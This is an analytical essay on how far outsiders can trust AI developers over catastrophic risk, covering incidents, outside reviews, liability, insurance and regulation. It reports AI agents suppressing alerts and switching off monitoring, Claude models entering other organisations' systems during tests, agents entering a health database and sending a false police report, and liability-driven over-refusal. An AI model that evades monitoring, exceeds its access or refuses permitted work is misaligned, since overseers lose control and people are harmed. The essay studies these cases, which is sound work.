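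In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face had to tell it about the attack. This resembles OpenAI's failure in early 2025 to look for ChatGPT users in distress. If OpenAI were practising triage, we would expect it to monitor its most dangerous models especially well, and here it did not. Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

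### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected to the real internet.

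On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three of the cases, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some records of tests with internet access. In August, staff collecting material for an outside review found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automated first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and found no other case as serious as those four.

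Anthropic searched thoroughly, but only after the damage, and the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is also fairly easy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier publications, so it knew that its models might behave like this if they ever got out of the test environment.

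Anthropic was not always so frank. Calvin's list includes a letter in which the company told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position, and Amodei agrees that it could have handled the matter better.

Anthropic received the top grade for current harms, but it still let its models into strangers' computers. This suggests that good everyday conduct doesn't guarantee care over larger dangers, though it could still be necessary for it. Speed seems to have been a common cause of the two companies' failures, since both were testing very capable models faster than they were checking the test environments. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both have since slowed some of their training to improve safety.

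### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has examined several developers more closely than journalists or courts can. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Letting outsiders look for such a danger is some evidence that a company takes it seriously.

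METR then reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

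When a model poses little risk only because its abilities are limited, the low risk is weak evidence of how careful its developer is. For example, a chatbot that can't explain chemistry needs no filter for chemical weapons. The risk also grows as models improve, unless the safeguards improve at least as fast.

METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

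METR had much more access for its next review, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind that review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a genuine safety concern, but a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such material from its competitors.

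Even full access would leave considerable doubt. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish test results, but it is hard to tell from them whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

### What employees fear

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of these insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

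Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Employees at several developers felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

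Anonymous sources who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, and two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the staff. Their fears about what executives will do are also not evidence that executives have done it. But OpenAI's staff were right in the last well-documented case where they disliked a model that managers wanted to launch, which was the flattering update.

Who has the final say on a launch therefore matters. After that update, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch. For catastrophic risks, a Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous models, but OpenAI's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove that power. The institute also couldn't identify any body inside Google DeepMind that can stop a launch without the executives' agreement.

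### Would the fear of ruin make developers careful?

Self-preservation gives developers a motive to prevent catastrophes that they lack for most everyday harms. OpenAI survived the flattery scandal and dozens of lawsuits, but a company whose model killed a million people would almost certainly not survive, and its executives might also be killed. This is the best reason to expect developers to take more care over catastrophes than over flattery.

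Financially, though, the motive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and could spend $800 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The average gain from the precaution then depends on how bad the catastrophe would be:

| Damage from the catastrophe | Average gain to society | Average gain to the developer | Developer's share |
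|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | 50% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $500 million | 5% |

The precaution is worth $800 million to society in the last two cases, but it is never worth that much to the developer, which can't lose more than it has. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a developer that bore only 5% of a harm made no effort to prevent it. Real executives also care about their families, their reputations and other people's lives, so they would probably do more than this calculation implies, but the threat of a lawsuit gives them little extra reason to do so.

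Developers also get much less practice at preventing catastrophes. When OpenAI launched the update that made its model flatter users, people complained at once and the company could restore an earlier version. Developers cannot learn from a series of engineered pandemics in the same way, so they have to learn from near misses, such as misuse attempts that a filter blocks or an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A company can learn a lot from these, but only if it notices them.

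Competition weakens the motive further. A developer that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while a rival that carries on may cause the same catastrophe anyway. Competitive pressure was already strong enough in October 2025 to lead OpenAI to declare a "Code Orange", partly over a chatbot's lack of warmth. The pressure will probably be greater when the model to be delayed could do much of a company's research.

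### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think developers' warnings about catastrophe are themselves harmful. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom are a form of hype that makes the technology seem more powerful than it is and draws attention away from people it already harms through exploitation, surveillance or discrimination.

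Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a similar case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, answer it by pointing to a much larger future danger. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, but none of them paused. Politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act at the time had been discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

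Kayser-Bril is right that the executives were inconsistent. Musk signed the call for a pause, and his company launched Grok eight months later. But the order of events in Brussels doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law. Ordinary lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States could have weakened it on their own. Kayser-Bril himself suggests that the executives more likely noticed how well the extinction story worked than agreed on a secret plan.

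Some experimental evidence also counts against the charge. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, not lawmakers' attention, which is more limited than the public's capacity for worry. Still, governments seem able to address both kinds of risk. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over its claims about ChatGPT's safety, and a month later California sued it over the Hugging Face attack.

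Work on catastrophic risk competes with work on everyday harm for a few very specialised researchers, but much less for money, ordinary engineers or the power to delay a launch. A developer that learns to monitor its models properly can use that skill against both kinds of harm. This makes triage a weaker excuse for leaving everyday harms unresolved. It also weakens the charge that catastrophic risk is a distraction, because both arguments depend on the assumption that effort spent on catastrophe reduces the effort available for everyday harm.

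### How much do everyday harms still add?

How OpenAI and Anthropic have handled catastrophic risk is now better evidence of their priorities than anything critics can infer from their models' flattery. Suppose again that we start with even odds that a developer is careless about catastrophe, and that an unfixed everyday harm multiplies those odds by 1.5. Suppose also that 40% of careless developers, but only 10% of careful ones, would go days without noticing an attack by their own agents. These percentages are also invented.

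The unnoticed attack alone raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 80%. Adding the unfixed harm raises it to 86% if the two are independent. The second increase is probably smaller than that, because one bad habit, such as not looking for trouble, could have produced both.

The direct evidence partly supports both forecasts. Developers have protected the public from biological weapons better than from most other misuse, as triage predicts. But four of them weakened their promises to pause as their models approached the thresholds, and OpenAI failed to monitor some of its most dangerous models, as carry-over predicts. Developers mostly kept the safeguards that customers hardly notice and weakened the promises that would have made them fall behind competitors.

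Everyday harms are more important as evidence when a company discloses little about its safety work. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey or take part in METR's pilot exercise. Outsiders know very little about how these companies test or guard their most capable models. Until they know more, xAI's handling of Grok's images remains some of the best evidence of how it would handle a more serious problem.

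## What would give outsiders good reason to trust a developer?

Outsiders can't see most of a developer's safety work, so they have to decide how far to trust what the developer says about it. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argue that a party's trustworthiness depends on its ability, benevolence and integrity.

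Ability means skill in the particular matter. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who relies on you, and not only for profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that person accepts, such as telling the truth and keeping promises. A surgeon could be kind and honest and still lack the skill to operate.

Evidence about a developer's priorities bears mainly on its goodwill and integrity. Meta's refusal of parental controls counts against its managers' goodwill towards teenagers, and four developers' weakened pledges to pause count against their integrity, but neither reveals much about the companies' engineering skill. Evidence about technical limits bears mainly on ability. OpenAI can't make its browser agent ignore every hidden instruction, but its head of security said so openly, which counts in favour of its integrity. Some failures could reflect badly on a developer's ability,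 its priorities or both. OpenAI may have missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face because it didn't know how to monitor them, or because it hadn't given monitoring enough priority.

Skill at one task is also poor evidence of skill at another. A developer may be good at blocking questions about pathogens but not know how to control a model that hides its intentions.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

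| Why the harm persists | What could reduce it | What would do little |
|---|---|---|
| The developer won't pay for a known safeguard | Liability, fines and mandatory reporting | More research into safeguards it already has |
| Nobody knows a good safeguard | Research funding, restricted releases or slower development | Fines alone |
| A careful developer would lose to careless rivals | Rules that bind all competitors at once | Replacing one company's managers |

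Liability and fines make a developer bear more of the harm its product causes. This removes the harm that remains because fixing it wasn't a priority, but not the harm that no known method can remove. Liability and fines can still make a developer withdraw a product it can't make safe.

If the race is the cause, new managers would face the same investors and rivals as the old ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. David Sacks, a White House adviser, responded by asking why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

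Developers can slow down a little without anyone's permission. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls that a very substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So the race doesn't excuse every rushed launch. However, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, so it could probably delay more easily than most developers.

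A delay long enough to lose the lead is much harder for one company to accept, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The companies would not need an agreement if a law required all of them to slow down.

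### Regular reports with earlier figures

Adler's proposal for regular reports on mental health risks is the easiest of the main remedies to adopt. In his essay, reprinted by DT Next, he notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety problems. Outsiders could compare each report with earlier figures to see whether a harm was shrinking and whether a promised fix had worked.

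The comparison is useful only if the developer keeps counting in the same way. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in two successive quarters. If the company's detector catches 80% of them in the first quarter and 50% in the second, the reported figure falls by more than a third, from 0.12% to 0.075%, although the true rate hasn't changed. A good report would therefore include results from the old and new detectors on the same conversations. It would also include how often the chatbot refused harmless requests, since a company can make almost any harm figure look better by refusing more.

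Developers don't yet have to publish figures this detailed. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but those rules mainly cover catastrophic risks. From July 2027, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. That count could rise because more users are in trouble or because the chatbot has become better at noticing them.

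Better figures could also lead outsiders to trust a developer too much on hidden dangers, much as BP's falling injury rates misled the company itself. Outsiders can make this less likely by choosing some of the tests themselves. Suppose a developer has 100 weaknesses and fixes only the 20 its report covers. An evaluator who checks ten of the 100 at random will find about eight unfixed.

### Lawsuits over defective chatbots

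The Center for Humane Technology wants developers to pay when a defective chatbot injures someone. It says product liability made cars, food and medicine safer. Whether product liability covers chatbots is still unsettled.

Lawsuits can also reveal what managers knew, because the people suing can demand internal documents. New Mexico's case against Meta produced the messages about parental controls, which a company would be unlikely to put in a voluntary report. Outsiders may learn more about a developer's goodwill and integrity from such documents than from the damages.

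Liability probably matters most when the injured person has no contract with the developer, like many of the women in Grok's images. It may change less for businesses that buy a model. Tsoy found similar results whether the provider was liable for accidents or, as in the basic model, only its business customers paid.

#### Would liability lead to surveillance?

In September 2025 Techdirt, a technology policy blog, objected that liability gives companies a reason to spy on their users. After the Raines sued, OpenAI said it sends human reviewers conversations in which users plan to hurt others, and that the reviewers may report imminent threats to the police. Techdirt argues that lawsuits only lead companies to monitor users and shift risk, and don't improve their judgement.

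The example doesn't quite fit the case. The Raines sued over a suicide, and OpenAI had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Several safeguards against self-harm also work without a human reading conversations, such as making the model flatter users less and offering help automatically. But the objection is right if courts ask only whether a company could have spotted a particular user in danger, because the safest course for the company is then to read everything. Courts could reduce that pressure by asking whether the chatbot's design was reasonably safe.

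Techdirt also doubts that American law allows such claims, because of the constitutional right to free speech. It cites a court that refused to hold a publisher liable when readers ate poisonous mushrooms that its encyclopedia had called safe. According to Techdirt, the publisher didn't know about the mistake. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that the company knew GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic. If they can prove this, the precedent may help OpenAI less.

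#### Would liability lead to over-refusal?

Suppose the answer to a medical question is worth $10 to the user and has a 1% chance of causing $500 of harm. The average harm is $5, so the answer is worth giving. But if the developer earns $2 from it and must pay for every mistake, it loses $3 on average and does better by refusing. The user then goes without a useful answer, and nobody can sue the developer for withholding it.

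Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever its product causes the harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care, so a careful developer could keep answering users' questions. But courts often judge care by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If every developer is careless, none of them looks negligent. A reasonable compromise might be negligence for ordinary advice and strict liability for catastrophes, where a few unnecessary refusals matter much less.

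### Could insurers price the risk?

Insurers routinely use small claims to estimate large ones. A delivery company whose vans have many minor collisions will pay more for cover against fatal crashes, because bad driving causes both. An insurer can also look at how quickly claims become rarer as they get larger, and extend the pattern to sizes it has never seen. In this invented example, a company has 100 claims a year of at least $1 million:

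| Size of claim | Claims a year if claims ten times larger are 10 times rarer | Claims a year if they are 30 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1 million | 100 | 100 |
| At least $10 million | 10 | 3.3 |
| At least $100 million | 1 | 0.11 |
| At least $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.004 |

Under one pattern, the insurer should expect a billion-dollar claim every ten years, and under the other, about every 270 years. A few years of mostly small claims may not show which pattern is correct. The method also assumes that small and large losses have the same causes, and the study of more than a thousand chemical plants found only weak evidence for that. An insurer would learn very little about the chance of an engineered pandemic from complaints about flattery. It would learn more from near misses, such as AI agents that escape onto the internet during testing.

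According to Trout, insurers with little data try to model how an accident could happen instead of relying on past claims. They have priced dangers they recognised, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but terrorism and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic caught them unprepared and caused ruinous losses. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases its charges partly on the results. An AI insurer could similarly send specialists to test a developer's monitoring.

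Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at a steep price, but the market would probably fail above about $500 million. A law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms would also change little, because the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries and other insurers would exclude catastrophes.

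Trout instead proposes requiring only the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, and banning them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. The developers could form a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk. Each co-owner would lose money when a rival was careless, so it would have a reason to demand better safeguards from the others.

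But $2 billion is small compared with a leading developer's value and tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The main benefit would therefore be an inspector that loses money if it is too lenient. Even that inspector might prefer to save money by helping a developer avoid liability, for example by keeping fewer records. Trout acknowledges this problem and thinks strict liability would reduce it, because there would be less to argue about in court. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

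### What can regulators demand?

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

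Testing would give the Commission evidence about a developer's ability that documents alone can't provide. The rules also apply to every developer that sells such models in the EU, so a careful company doesn't lose out to a careless rival there. But the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models like those that attacked Hugging Face. The Act's duty to report serious incidents is also unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should interpret that duty according to its purpose, because the Act's definition of an incident was written for AI systems rather than the models inside them.

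The US Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Such an inquiry is a good way to check a company's integrity, because investigators can compare its public claims with what its staff wrote at the time. But the public learns little until the agency publishes its findings or sues.

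### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so he can't consistently object when outsiders ask to check those choices. He doesn't object, and he writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from a law:

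- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training an advanced model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
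- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

Outside evaluators with access to the developer would probably do most to justify trust. They could see whether anybody was watching the test agents and whether managers had overruled a warning, which a safety score doesn't show. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators who have this kind of access. But a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so a legal right of access would be much better.

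Anthropic has also adopted its own 14-day waiting period. The legally required version would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A developer can probably accept a two-week delay on its own, but it may be unwilling to wait three months unless its rivals must wait too.

None of this is law. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill on independent evaluation, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say they want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

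#### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Large companies can afford audits that might ruin a small rival, and a slower race benefits whoever is ahead. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. Their agreement is not reassuring, because companies that wanted to protect themselves from newcomers would also agree on rules.

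The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers before it leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), citing Politico, says the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. It would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still go easy on its client.

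Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. Amodei's essay, published about six weeks after the leak, is noticeably stricter than the draft. He drops the requirement that a risk be imminent and says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

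The change suggests that public criticism works, and that Anthropic's first offer was not its best. But a rule can be good even if a company benefits from it. The useful test is whether each clause would restrain the company that proposed it. The power to block internal training would restrain Anthropic, which could no longer decide alone when to build its next model. Amodei's call for tighter controls on selling chips to China would mostly restrain its competitors. Lawmakers could adopt the power to block training without the chip controls, and could have the government choose and pay the evaluators.

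### The suit to stop the race

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The non-profits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (Associated Press, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

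Platkin LLP, which filed the complaint, bases much of its case on the executives' own warnings of catastrophe. It also lists incidents in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The firm argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models. The companies couldn't answer that argument by showing that they mean well, because it is about their ability.

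The remedy addresses the problem as diagnosed, and naming five rivals keeps any one of them from taking the lead by being left out of the order. Florida, by contrast, asked a judge in September to bar only OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, and that rules should cover the whole industry. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

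To grant the order the non-profits want, a judge would have to decide that developing advanced AI is itself unlawful, based on a general consumer protection law and predictions that experts dispute. The order would not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. No defendant had responded in court when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared, a day after the filing. To defeat the claim about control, the companies may have to produce evidence that their safeguards work, which outsiders could then examine.
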